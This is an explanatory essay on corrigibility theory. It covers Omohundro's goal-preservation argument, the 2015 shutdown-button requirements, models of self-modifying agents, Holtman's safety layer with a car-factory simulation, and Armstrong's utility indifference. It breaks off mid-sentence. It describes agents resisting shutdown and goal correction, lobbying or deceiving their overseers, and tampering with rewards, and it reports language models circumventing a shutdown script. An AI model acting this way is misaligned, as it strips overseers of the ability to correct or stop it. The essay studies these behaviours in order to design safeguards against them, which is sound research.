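# Agents that reason about preserving their own utility function, and the conditions under which a safety layer is proven to work

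## Why an agent's attachment to its goals is a safety problem

An artificial agent is a program that has an objective, predicts the results of its available actions, and takes whichever action best serves that objective. In many designs the objective is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every course of events. An agent that maximises a utility function usually has a reason to stop people from changing it, because the agent would then pursue something else, which is a loss by its current standard. This makes the agent hard to correct, which matters because designers rarely get a complicated objective right the first time, and a more capable agent has more ways to get around someone who tries to fix it.

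Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it does not resist attempts by authorised people to change its goals or switch it off. Some have tried to build this property into agents and prove mathematically that it holds. The fullest attempt is *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), first released in 2019. It models agents that can reason about preserving their own utility function, adds a safety layer to them, and proves that the layer keeps them corrigible in a large class of environments that Holtman calls "non-hostile". The proof depends on stated conditions, which an environment may not meet.

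### How a utility-maximising agent chooses

Time in these models runs in steps. At each step the world is in some *world state*, a complete description of how things stand, and the agent picks one *action*. The action leads to a new world state, or to one of several with different probabilities. A *reward function* scores each single move from one world state to the next. The utility function then adds up the rewards over time, usually with *discounting*, which means that later rewards count for less. If γ is the discount factor, a number such as 0.9, the utility of a sequence of rewards is

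r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent takes the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

A workshop robot with a dull blade receives a reward of 1 for every plank it cuts. It has two steps left and a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it starts cutting immediately, it produces five planks in each step, for a discounted reward of 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. If it spends the first step sharpening the blade, it has a 0.8 probability of succeeding and cutting 13 planks in the second step; otherwise the blade snaps and it cuts none. The expected discounted reward for sharpening is 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 13) = 9.36, so the robot starts cutting. Without discounting, it would sharpen the blade first, because the expected reward would be 10.4, compared with 10 for cutting immediately.

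Now suppose the robot foresees that a technician will come in after the first step and reprogram it to earn its rewards by sweeping the floor. A sweeping robot cuts no planks, so under the robot's current reward function that future is worth 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. Suppose the robot can also keep the technician out by locking the workshop door, which takes as long as cutting one plank. Locking the door is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5, so the robot locks it. The robot's "attachment" to cutting planks consists entirely of this difference in value, without any programmed dislike of technicians.

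### Omohundro's argument

The best-known general version of this reasoning is Steve Omohundro's. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which came out in a conference volume in February 2008, predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave on the paper in March 2008, goes through the steps. Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

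1. The agent takes the actions that it expects to score best by the utility function it has now.
2. It can predict the effects of changes to itself, and a new utility function would change everything it does from then on.
3. An agent that works towards a different utility function will usually score worse by the present one.

The agent will therefore usually choose an action that prevents a change to its goals over one that allows it. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal. He argued similarly that a robot that judges possible futures by how much chess it plays will try to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off.

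Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His definition allows for a designer to counteract them.

The word "usually" in the third premise also matters, because Omohundro listed three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to its own stored utility function. If it rewards the agent for as long as the stored value is zero, for instance, the agent would do best by rewriting it. Second, an agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is game-theoretic. An agent may gain by giving itself a desire for revenge even when this harms it, and letting its rivals see that desire, since that makes its threats believable. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give a more cooperative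 example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts and other agents become more willing to deal with it. Omohundro thought the first two exceptions unlikely to matter. The third is harder to dismiss because it requires only other agents who offer something in return for the change.

Philosophers now discuss the argument as part of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists "final goal preservation" among the commonly suggested intermediate goals and gives the standard example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips and so protects that goal from tampering.

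Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this step in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. It pursues the goal until the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing to pursue it. A critic discussing the paper on the online forum LessWrong answered with one of the paper's own examples, slightly simplified. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting it blue.

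This dispute about what rationality requires of every agent may remain unresolved. The argument has little force against the agents in the corrigibility proofs, because their designers stipulate the disputed point. Those agents evaluate the whole future, including the part after a change of goals, by the utility function they have when they choose. (Later work established mathematically which agents protect their goals and which do not.) The author who took part in the LessWrong discussion conceded something close to this limit on the argument, writing that the paper's target is narrow and that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals.

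In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection, which concerns self-preservation but also applies to goal preservation. Staying on could serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. The agent might also give weight to human preferences, which could favor shutdown. Concluding that it will resist requires assumptions about its goals and how it balances them, and Thorstad finds that the usual presentations leave these out. He is right that the argument alone does not show that most advanced systems will resist their operators. But designers of safety layers still have reason to plan for resistance, because some plausible utility functions would produce it and nobody can be sure beforehand of having avoided them.

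Experiments on language models are only loosely relevant here. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models circumvented the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But the models had instructions to finish the task, and a team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the three leading models it tested. The behaviour looks more like confusion over which instruction took priority than like an agent protecting its utility function.

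### The five requirements of 2015

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced corrigibility as a research problem, begins by describing a corrigible agent informally. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself and builds new systems.

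To get something they could do mathematics on, they shrank the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers supply two utility functions, one for normal operation and one that rewards shutting down, and the task is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
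3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build sub-agents and successor agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. A *sub-agent* is a separate agent that it builds; a *successor agent* is what the agent itself becomes after a change.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal utility function.

Soares and colleagues require that an agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. If an agent assigns too much utility to shutdown and cannot reach the button itself, it might deliberately do something harmful so that its programmers rush to press it. A designer also has to avoid setting that utility too low, since the agent will then spend effort on keeping the programmers away from the button. Thorstad drops the ban on seeking shutdown from his own version of the problem, on the ground that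 an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

The clause on sub-agents is there because shutting down one machine may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agents that machine has built may never receive the shutdown signal, and if they build further agents, the problem can spread. This clause is also in tension with the demand for normal performance. Making every new piece of equipment obey a stop signal takes resources, and an agent that cared only about its normal work would not spend them. Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should be willing to spend on this and had no answer. None of the designs they examined met all five requirements, and they described the problem as wide open.

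Soares and colleagues also rejected two quick fixes. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it keeps learning from people. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and trust that it will stop doing anything that makes them unhappy. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. The second is to penalise the agent for actions such as deceiving its programmers or blocking the shutdown button. Penalties leave the original incentive in place, so the agent looks for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of "deception" misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a design in which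 the incentive never arises.

### Safety layers and boundary conditions

Holtman addressed the same five requirements with a *safety layer*, a set of terms that a designer adds to an agent's baseline reward function to make the agent corrigible whatever that baseline is. The main term is a one-off reward given when the button is pressed, which is meant to make the agent indifferent to whether that happens. The layer does not fix faults in the baseline, but it should keep the agent from interfering when people find a fault and try to fix it. Holtman compares this with nuclear plants and aircraft, where regulators require several layers of protection because any one may fail. He adds that the discovery of a fault "might not always be a survivable event", so it is still worth designing the baseline carefully.

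Most present-day machines need none of this. A self-driving car, for example, can have an emergency switch that nothing under the car's control can reach. The difficulty starts with agents that can acquire new ways to act on the world. Holtman notes that any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do this.

A proof that a safety layer works depends on *boundary conditions*, which are assumptions about the agent or its environment. If they don't hold, the theorem doesn't apply. Similarly, an engineer's calculation that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes assumes a certain grade of steel, sound foundations, and a load of no more than 40 tonnes. If a 60-tonne crane drives onto the bridge, the calculation is still correct, but it can't be used to predict whether the bridge will stand.

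One of Holtman's conditions excludes environments in which some process overwrites the agent's reward function or makes it worthwhile for the agent to give the function up. He acknowledges needing a restriction of this kind, since no design can be corrigible in every conceivable universe. Anyone relying on such a result must therefore check both that the conclusion follows from the conditions and that the conditions hold where the agent will run. The second check is harder for an agent than for a bridge. Engineers can weigh the vehicles that will cross a bridge, but they can't measure the whole world that way, and the agent's own actions may change whether a condition holds.

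### The car factory

Holtman works through his ideas on a toy example, an agent in charge of a car factory. At first people like petrol cars, which are cheaper because they need no expensive battery pack. Over time they discover disadvantages, and after some deliberation they decide that petrol production should stop. They then press a button that changes how the agent earns its rewards. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 after it; an electric car earns 1 throughout. The example thus has two reward functions, a baseline reward R_N that applies before the press and a shutdown reward R_S that applies after it:

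R_N = 2 × (new petrol cars) + 1 × (new electric cars)

R_S = −2 × (new petrol cars) + 1 × (new electric cars)

"Shutdown" here means that the factory stops making petrol cars but stays open. Holtman suggests reading the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the three numbers as profit margins.

In each step the agent chooses one of five actions:

| Action | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
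|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press | 18 | −18 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press | 18 | −18 |
| Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the agent never lobbies, people press the button at the end of step 6. Each act of lobbying moves the press by an amount Holtman calls the agent's lobbying power. This amount reflects how clever the agent is, what loopholes remain in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist lobbying.

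The button press halves the most utility the agent can get per step, from 20 to 10, with the 10 coming from electric cars. Over a factory lifetime of 25 steps, with Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, an agent that nobody corrected would collect a total utility of about 186. If the press comes after step 6 and there is no lobbying, the agent collects about 140, roughly a quarter less.

Delaying the button press by one step lets the agent earn 20 instead of 10 in step 7, a gain worth about 5.3 when discounted to the first step. Each act of lobbying means giving up one petrol car, which is a reward of at most 2. If one act delays the press by a full step, the agent therefore has a reason to interfere, even though neither reward function mentions the button, the people or their deliberations.

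## How a model lets an agent reason about its own utility function

In the car factory, the agent can delay the button press, but nobody can rewrite R_N or R_S. Proving whether an agent will protect its goals requires a model in which those goals can change and the agent can predict the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents such a model and uses it to determine when Omohundro's argument holds.

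### Actions that also change the agent

The model starts from a standard setup in which the agent takes an action and receives an observation at each step. The *history* is everything that has happened so far, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent's beliefs give a probability for each next observation, and a function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues call u a utility function, but it scores one step at a time, like the reward functions in the car factory. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these scores, so replacing u also replaces its overall utility function.

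The model's one change is to make each action a pair: what the agent does to the world, and what the agent will be at the next step. In the *policy modification* version, the agent chooses its next policy. In the *utility modification* version, it chooses its next reward function and from then on follows the best policy for that function. An agent that wants to stay as it is chooses the policy or function it already has.

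The agent can't choose from all policies. A policy assigns an action to every history, so if every policy could be part of an action, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Everitt and colleagues avoid this contradiction by naming some policies (the names could be program texts) and letting the agent pick a name.

In the model, the agent can turn itself into anything that has a name, at any moment, which no real machine can do. This exaggeration is deliberate, because if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goals alone, so will an agent with fewer ways to change itself. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A policy is a rule for what to do given everything observed so far, so a program that plays better after a thousand games may still be following a single policy.

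### Three ways to value the future

Whether the agent changes itself depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Write h for the history so far, a for the action, h′ for the history one step later, and E for the expected value over the possible observations. At time t the agent has a policy π and a reward function uₜ, and its action settles the policy πₜ₊₁ and the function uₜ₊₁ that it will have next. V(h′, π) is the value of everything after h′ if π picks the actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions:

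Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁) ]

In each line, the term with u scores the coming step, and the term with V covers everything later. A hedonistic agent scores every step with the utility function it will have after that step. Ignorant and realistic agents both use uₜ to score the whole future, but the ignorant agent predicts that it will keep following π however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent predicts that it will follow πₜ₊₁ from the next step.

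A hedonistic agent maximizes its value by giving itself a utility function that always returns 1 (Theorem 14 in the paper). No utility function in the model can return more than 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Setting u to 1 achieves this maximum regardless of what the agent does to the world. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, and could be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which of these would happen.

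An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification (Theorem 15). Two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one point get the same value. The ignorant formula uses π for all later actions, so the choice of successor changes neither the expected observations nor the scores. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid a change that would ruin it, such as damaging its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

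Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function for its original reward function u₁, then every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by u₁. Suppose the agent is considering a successor that would act worse than the original policy, measured by u₁, after at least one possible observation. Because the agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, this one worse response makes the expected value of installing the successor lower than the value of keeping the original. An optimal agent therefore won't install it. Any successor it does install also acts optimally, so the same argument applies at every later step.

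Everitt and colleagues admit that part of this is nearly a tautology, since a realistic agent scores well by u₁ because it maximises u₁. The theorem also shows that the agent's successors will score as well as the original would have. The successors may still differ from the original in harmless ways, such as running faster code that makes the same decisions.

They also prove that an optimal policy exists even when there are infinitely many modifications to choose from. They take the best policy for an agent that cannot modify itself and have it always choose itself as its successor. The world responds only to the agent's outward actions, so no scheme of self-modification can do better than this policy.

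### A chess player that can rewrite its goal

The paper's running example is an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move, it receives a description of the board and a score between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its reward function returns that score. The agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets a certain command make its reward function return 1 every time.

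Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the ceiling is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that honest play earns 0.5 per step on average, or 0.5 × 10 = 5 over an unending future, that an agent that no longer cares about chess would earn only 0.1 per step by the old function, and that giving the command doesn't use up a move.

The hedonistic agent compares 5 for playing on with 10 for giving the command, and gives the command. The realistic agent works out what its successor would do. If it gave the command, it would still earn 0.5 in the current step but only 0.1 in each later step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.4. This is less than the 5 for playing on, so it declines. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess in either case, so it sees no difference between the two options.

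| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects future actions from | Value of playing on | Value of setting u to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later reward functions | Its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present reward function | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present reward function | Its later policies | 5 | 1.4 |

The table omits one combination, an agent that scores the future with its later reward functions and also foresees its later policies. Everitt and colleagues note that the hedonistic result holds for this agent too. They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current function. The "only if" covers just these four combinations, so the possibility could also be harmless for an agent that values the future on some quite different principle.

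### What the theorem about realistic agents assumes

Theorem 16 requires that neither the agent's beliefs nor its reward functions depend on modifications. What the agent observes next can depend on its moves but not on what it has done to itself. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals are intact and closed to the environment. It has real consequences, though, because it excludes two of Omohundro's exceptions. In the revenge case, what the agent observes does depend on its modifications, and a utility function that refers to its own stored value depends on them directly. (The exception about saving memory does not arise, because memory is free in the model.)

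The agent also knows exactly what each modification will do, since the action contains the new policy or utility function. A robot that patches its code from a computer terminal cannot be sure what the patch will do. Everitt and colleagues name the agent's exact knowledge as the next assumption to relax, so that an agent could learn the effects of its modifications.

In this model, only the agent can change itself. No technician can reprogram it, and nobody can restore the chess player's old reward function after it has set the new one. This omission matters a good deal for corrigibility, which concerns changes that other people make to an agent. Everitt and colleagues point to a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment can change the agent.

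The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent reaches. A chess-playing agent that always opens with the king's pawn might install a successor that plays absurdly after any other first move. In the model, this does not lower the agent's utility, because no such game will occur. If something the model left out led to such a game, the guarantee would not apply.

Even when all of this holds, the theorem covers only the function, not its inputs. The chess player won't change its reward function to return 1, but it might tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem and reserve the word *wireheading* for it.

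In these results, "harmless" means harmless as measured by u₁, which Everitt and colleagues assume captures what people want. If it doesn't, they write, the same theorem implies that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct u₁. They also write that a realistic agent whose reward function is meant to improve as it learns about human values will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. In their other example, an agent is made to try unpromising actions now and then so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. The agent may remove this habit because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

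Later research on reward tampering kept the same criterion. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna used causal diagrams to work out when a learning agent gains by interfering with the process that rewards it. One design that removes this incentive has the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, but this also makes the agent hard to correct.

### Hibbard's proposition and the Gödel machine

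Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a narrower result. His main concern was agents that delude themselves by feeding their own sensors false observations that score well. He proposed a kind of utility function that avoids this, at least in two worked examples, and then had to consider whether an agent might simply rewrite that function. His policies, too, return both an action and a next policy. The value of a policy π after a history h is

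v(π, h) = u(h) + γv(π′, ha′)

where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π picks. Since u stays fixed while π′ takes over, this is a realistic agent in the later terminology.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that the optimal policy, π\*, always picks itself as its successor. He assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. If π\* switched to another policy π′, then π′ would have to be worth strictly more, so it would do better than π\* after at least one next observation. This contradicts the definition of π\*, which picks the most valuable combination of action and successor after every history.

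The ban on reading the program serves much the same purpose as the assumption that observations don't depend on modifications, and the ban on writing to it keeps other people from changing the agent. The rule about strict improvement is more doubtful. Hibbard defends it by arguing that an agent has no reason to change itself if it gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues reply that with this rule the proposition also holds for ignorant agents, since an agent that is indifferent to every modification never finds a strict improvement. An ignorant agent would then be safe only because of how it happens to break ties. Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself, while they showed that every optimal policy avoids modifications that affect its actions. A designer who can't control which optimal policy an agent ends up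 with needs the stronger result.

Both papers cite an older design, the *Gödel machine*, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its initial code and its utility function. The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites of the machine's own software and tries to prove, for each one, that

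utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing to search.

When the machine finds a proof in time, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes this test is the best choice available, not just an improvement on the current code. This is because the test compares the rewrite with continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite therefore fails if waiting would yield more utility.

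The Gödel machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The realistic agent uses the same criterion. Schmidhuber allows for such a rewrite and Hibbard's proposition rules it out, but the two are consistent because they treat computation differently. The Gödel machine takes time to compute and its utility function accounts for that time, so a rewrite can raise utility by making the machine faster. In Schmidhuber's extreme case, a machine that gets the most utility by repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible, may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Computation never lowers utility for Hibbard's agent or the realistic agent, so they have nothing to gain from running faster.

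Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version with "≥" in place of ">", in which the machine makes any change it can prove does no harm. This version comes closer to the freedom that Everitt and colleagues allow. In both versions, the machine must pass up improvements it can't prove.

### Putting the reward function inside the world

Holtman needed a model that also covers other people changing the agent, which Everitt and colleagues left out. He therefore treats everything as part of one physical process. Each world state includes a record of all the earlier ones. A function p gives the probability that an action a turns one state into another, and it accounts for the effects of people, institutions, the weather and any machines the agent has built.

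The model treats steering a mechanical arm with digital commands and influencing a person with messages alike, as actions with consequences. The list of possible actions includes commands for every device and sub-agent that could ever exist, which allows for new equipment. A command to something the agent hasn't built yet has no effect.

Holtman first describes a simpler agent whose reward function sits outside this world, where nothing can touch it. He calls such a function "Platonic". If x is the present world state and y the next one, the value of being in x is

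Vₓ(x) = maxₐ Σ_y p(x, a, y) · [ R(x, y) + γVₓ(y) ]

The symbol Σ_y means the sum over all possible next states, and maxₐ means taking the best action. However intelligent this agent is, it makes no effort to protect R, because no action could make R any safer. The workshop robot that locked out the technician would leave the door open if its reward function were Platonic, because the technician couldn't change the function and locking the door would only lose the robot a plank.

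Many papers on AI use Platonic reward functions because they are simple. Soares and colleagues used one when they found that a design gave the agent no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman argues that this finding comes partly from the model, because an agent that cannot lose its reward function will never show an incentive to keep it.

In his full model Holtman splits the world state in two. One part, r, is the reward function that the agent currently has, and the other part, x, is the rest of the world. He writes the whole state as rx and the next state as sy, where s is the reward function that the agent has one step later. If nothing changes the function, s is the same as r. The agent's choice is

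π\*(rx) = the action a that maximises Σ_sy p(rx, a, sy) · [ r(rx, sy) + γV(r, sy) ]

and the value function is

V(r_c, rx) = Σ_sy p(rx, π\*(rx), sy) · [ r_c(rx, sy) + γV(r_c, sy) ]

V has two inputs because two reward functions may be involved. The function r_c scores the results however far ahead the agent looks, while the reward function inside the state determines what the agent will do at that moment. The Platonic formula used a single "max" for both, which works only if the future agent has the same goals as the present one. An agent whose state contains the reward function s will take the action that is best by s, which may be a poor one by r_c. Holtman therefore replaces the "max" with π\*(rx), the action the agent in that state will actually take, and uses r_c to score the result.

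Suppose the agent in the car factory has two steps left, the button will have no effect, and γ is 0.9. In the current step it will build 10 petrol cars for a reward of 20. It can also raise the reward for an electric car in R_N from 1 to 3 without building fewer cars. If it leaves R_N alone, it will build 10 more petrol cars in the last step, for a total of 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38. If it makes the change, its successor will build 10 electric cars, because the new function gives 30 for them and only 20 for petrol cars. The present agent still values those electric cars at 10, by the old function, so its total would be 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29. This is less than 38, so it leaves R_N alone. An agent that scored the last step by the new function would get 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47 and make the change, as the hedonistic chess player did.

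The agent has an incentive to protect the behaviour its reward function produces, rather than the function's exact form. If the change raised the reward for an electric car only to 1.5, the successor would still build petrol cars and both futures would be worth 38. Holtman ran a version of this test in his simulator, with an agent that already had the safety layer's correction term and could alter R_N at step 3. The agent was indifferent about making the change when the new reward for an electric car was 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and never made the change when it was 2, 2.5 or 3. At 2, the successor would have no preference between petrol and electric cars, so the agent avoided the change because the successor might build electric ones.

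This kind of drift would complicate a proof, so Holtman adds a rule like Hibbard's. When actions are equally good, the agent takes one that leaves its reward function unchanged, if there is one. His proof also assumes, as condition C1, that the agent's chosen action leaves the reward function unchanged in every world state.

Holtman describes his agent as similar in design to the realistic agent, and he cites Everitt and colleagues for the result that such agents have an incentive to keep their reward functions equivalent. The result applies only partly to his agent, because Theorem 16 assumes that the world does not respond to what the agent does to itself and never modifies it from outside. In Holtman's model, p depends on both r and s, so the world can respond to the agent's reward function, and it can also change that function whatever the agent does. In the two-step example, the agent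 loses 9 by altering R_N. If someone rewarded it for the alteration with more than 9, measured by the old function, the agent would make the alteration. Holtman accepts this and notes that the incentive gives no "absolute guarantee" of preservation.

Putting reward functions inside the states they score also creates a logical difficulty. Holtman defines r as a member of the set of all possible reward functions. But a reward function takes whole world states as input, and each state contains a reward function. Taken literally, the set would have to be larger than itself. Everitt and colleagues avoided this problem by giving names to policies. Hudson (2025) splits the state in much the same way as Holtman and suggests a similar remedy in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The reward function would take as input the physical form in which the machine stores a reward function, such as a pattern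 in memory. Only functions with a physical form would then count as possible, which loses nothing of practical importance because no machine could run the others.

The agent's best action also depends on what its possible successors would do, which depends on what their successors would do. In a factory that runs for 25 steps, one can work backwards from the last step. For an agent with no last step, Hudson defines optimal behaviour as an equilibrium, in which the policy for each possible goal is the best one given the policies for all the others.

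### What stays outside the world

Holtman moves only the reward function into the world. He leaves the discount factor outside to keep the notation compact, so nothing that happens in the model can change how much the agent cares about the future. Hudson instead defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor, so changing either one changes the goal. The difference could matter in practice, because an agent whose discount factor was set to 0 would consider only its next reward and would have no reason to use resources to protect its reward function for later.

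The machinery that predicts the results of actions and picks the best one also stays outside the world state, so in this model a process can take away the agent's goal but not its intelligence. Some damage to the machinery could still be modeled as a strange new reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is the best policy for some reward function, namely one that gives full reward whenever the agent does what that policy would do. Holtman also sketches a way to move more of the machinery into the world state, which would hold a whole decision procedure F in place of r. The agent would then do whatever F computes from the state. He says the same type of design and proof would work for such an agent.

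The reward functions use sensor readings, such as a count of new cars, and Holtman assumes that these readings are correct. He acknowledges that something built to look like a car could fool a real sensor, but sets that problem aside. An agent could fill its yard with dummy cars to raise the count without changing its reward function.

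## The reward correction that makes an agent indifferent to the stop button

Holtman designed his safety layer using a simulator of the car factory. The simulated agent predicts the future by running a copy of the toy world's rules, so it always predicts each plan's outcome correctly and finds the best plan. Holtman first ran the agent without a safety layer and varied its lobbying power, the number of steps by which one act of lobbying moves the button press.

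| Lobbying power | Acts of lobbying in 25 steps | When people press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | After step 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | After step 7 |
| 0.3 | 4 | After step 8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | After step 12 |
| 0.6 | 12 | After step 14 |
| 0.8 | 23 | After step 25 |
| 1.0 | 19 | After step 25 |
| 2.0 | 10 | Not in the factory's lifetime |
| 5.0 | 4 | Not in the factory's lifetime |

Lobbying is worthwhile even for the weakest lobbyist. A power of 0.1 moves the button press from time 6 to 6.1, and because the factory runs in whole steps, this postpones the press to the end of step 7. The agent gains 5.3 from the delay and loses only about 1.2, after discounting, by giving up the petrol car in step 6.

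At a lobbying power of 0.6, Holtman's usual setting, the agent lobbies in 12 of the first 14 steps and raises its total utility from about 140 to about 157. This recovers a little over a third of the utility it would have lost to the button press. With a power below 1, the agent can only delay the press, because each step brings it closer by more than lobbying pushes it back. With a power of 1 or more, the agent can keep making petrol cars until the factory closes, and the more power it has, the less lobbying this takes.

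If any time remains after the button is pressed, the agent switches to electric cars at once, so it meets the first of the five requirements. It fails the second because it has an incentive to prevent the button press.

### Balancing the rewards by hand

The simplest remedy is to adjust the reward for an electric car after the press. Holtman varied this reward while keeping the lobbying power at 0.6. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and for an earlier one when it was 2.5, 3 or 3.5. It didn't lobby when the reward was 2, because ten electric cars then earn 20 per step, the same as ten petrol cars before the press.

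Soares and colleagues had proved something similar for a smaller model with three stages: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose shutting down after a press is worth a fixed amount c. If the agent acts honestly, there is a 50% chance of a press, and the outcome is worth 10 if no press follows. Deceiving the programmers cuts the chance of a press to 10%, but the outcome without a press is then worth only 9. Deception is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c and honesty 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, so the agent deceives them if c is below 7.75. If deception instead raised the chance of a press to 90%, with the same drop from 10 to 9, the agent would choose it for any c above 10.25.

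The agent behaves as intended when c is between those two figures, but this range narrows if manipulation lowers the value by less. If deception lowered the value only to 9.9, c would have to lie between about 9.78 and 10.03. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest setting c to the most utility the agent could get without a press, which is 10 here.

But designers have to find this number before they start the agent. Holtman points out that if people wait until the button is pressed to choose the new reward, the agent can lobby them about that choice too. The balance may also not last. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, so it has far more to lose from shutting down. In the factory, a new line that built 20 petrol cars per step would have the same effect, because petrol would then earn 40 and a reward of 2 per electric car would no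 longer match it.

### Armstrong's indifference

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed a method that doesn't need the number in advance. He imagined an AI whose makers have rigged it with explosives and keep a person ready at the detonator. This adds little safety if the AI can plan to seize the detonator first. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as getting away with its plan, it would have no reason to interfere with the detonator, and a plan that ignores the detonator is simpler and more likely to work.

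People can't set those two values equal by hand if the AI's utility function is too complicated for them to follow. Armstrong's solution uses a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the detonation goes ahead. For every possible history up to X, the designer changes the utility of the worlds in which it goes ahead:

new utility = old utility − average old utility if it goes ahead + average old utility if it doesn't

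The two outcomes of X now have the same average utility after any history, so the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X. Its makers can then set that probability so that the detonation almost always works, without having to understand the utility function.

People had sometimes suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever push its off button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objects that "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. His method changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

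The later paper extends the method from destroying an agent to changing its goals. Suppose the agent maximises u and receives a signal to maximise v instead. A random process on the wire almost always lets the signal through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility function becomes

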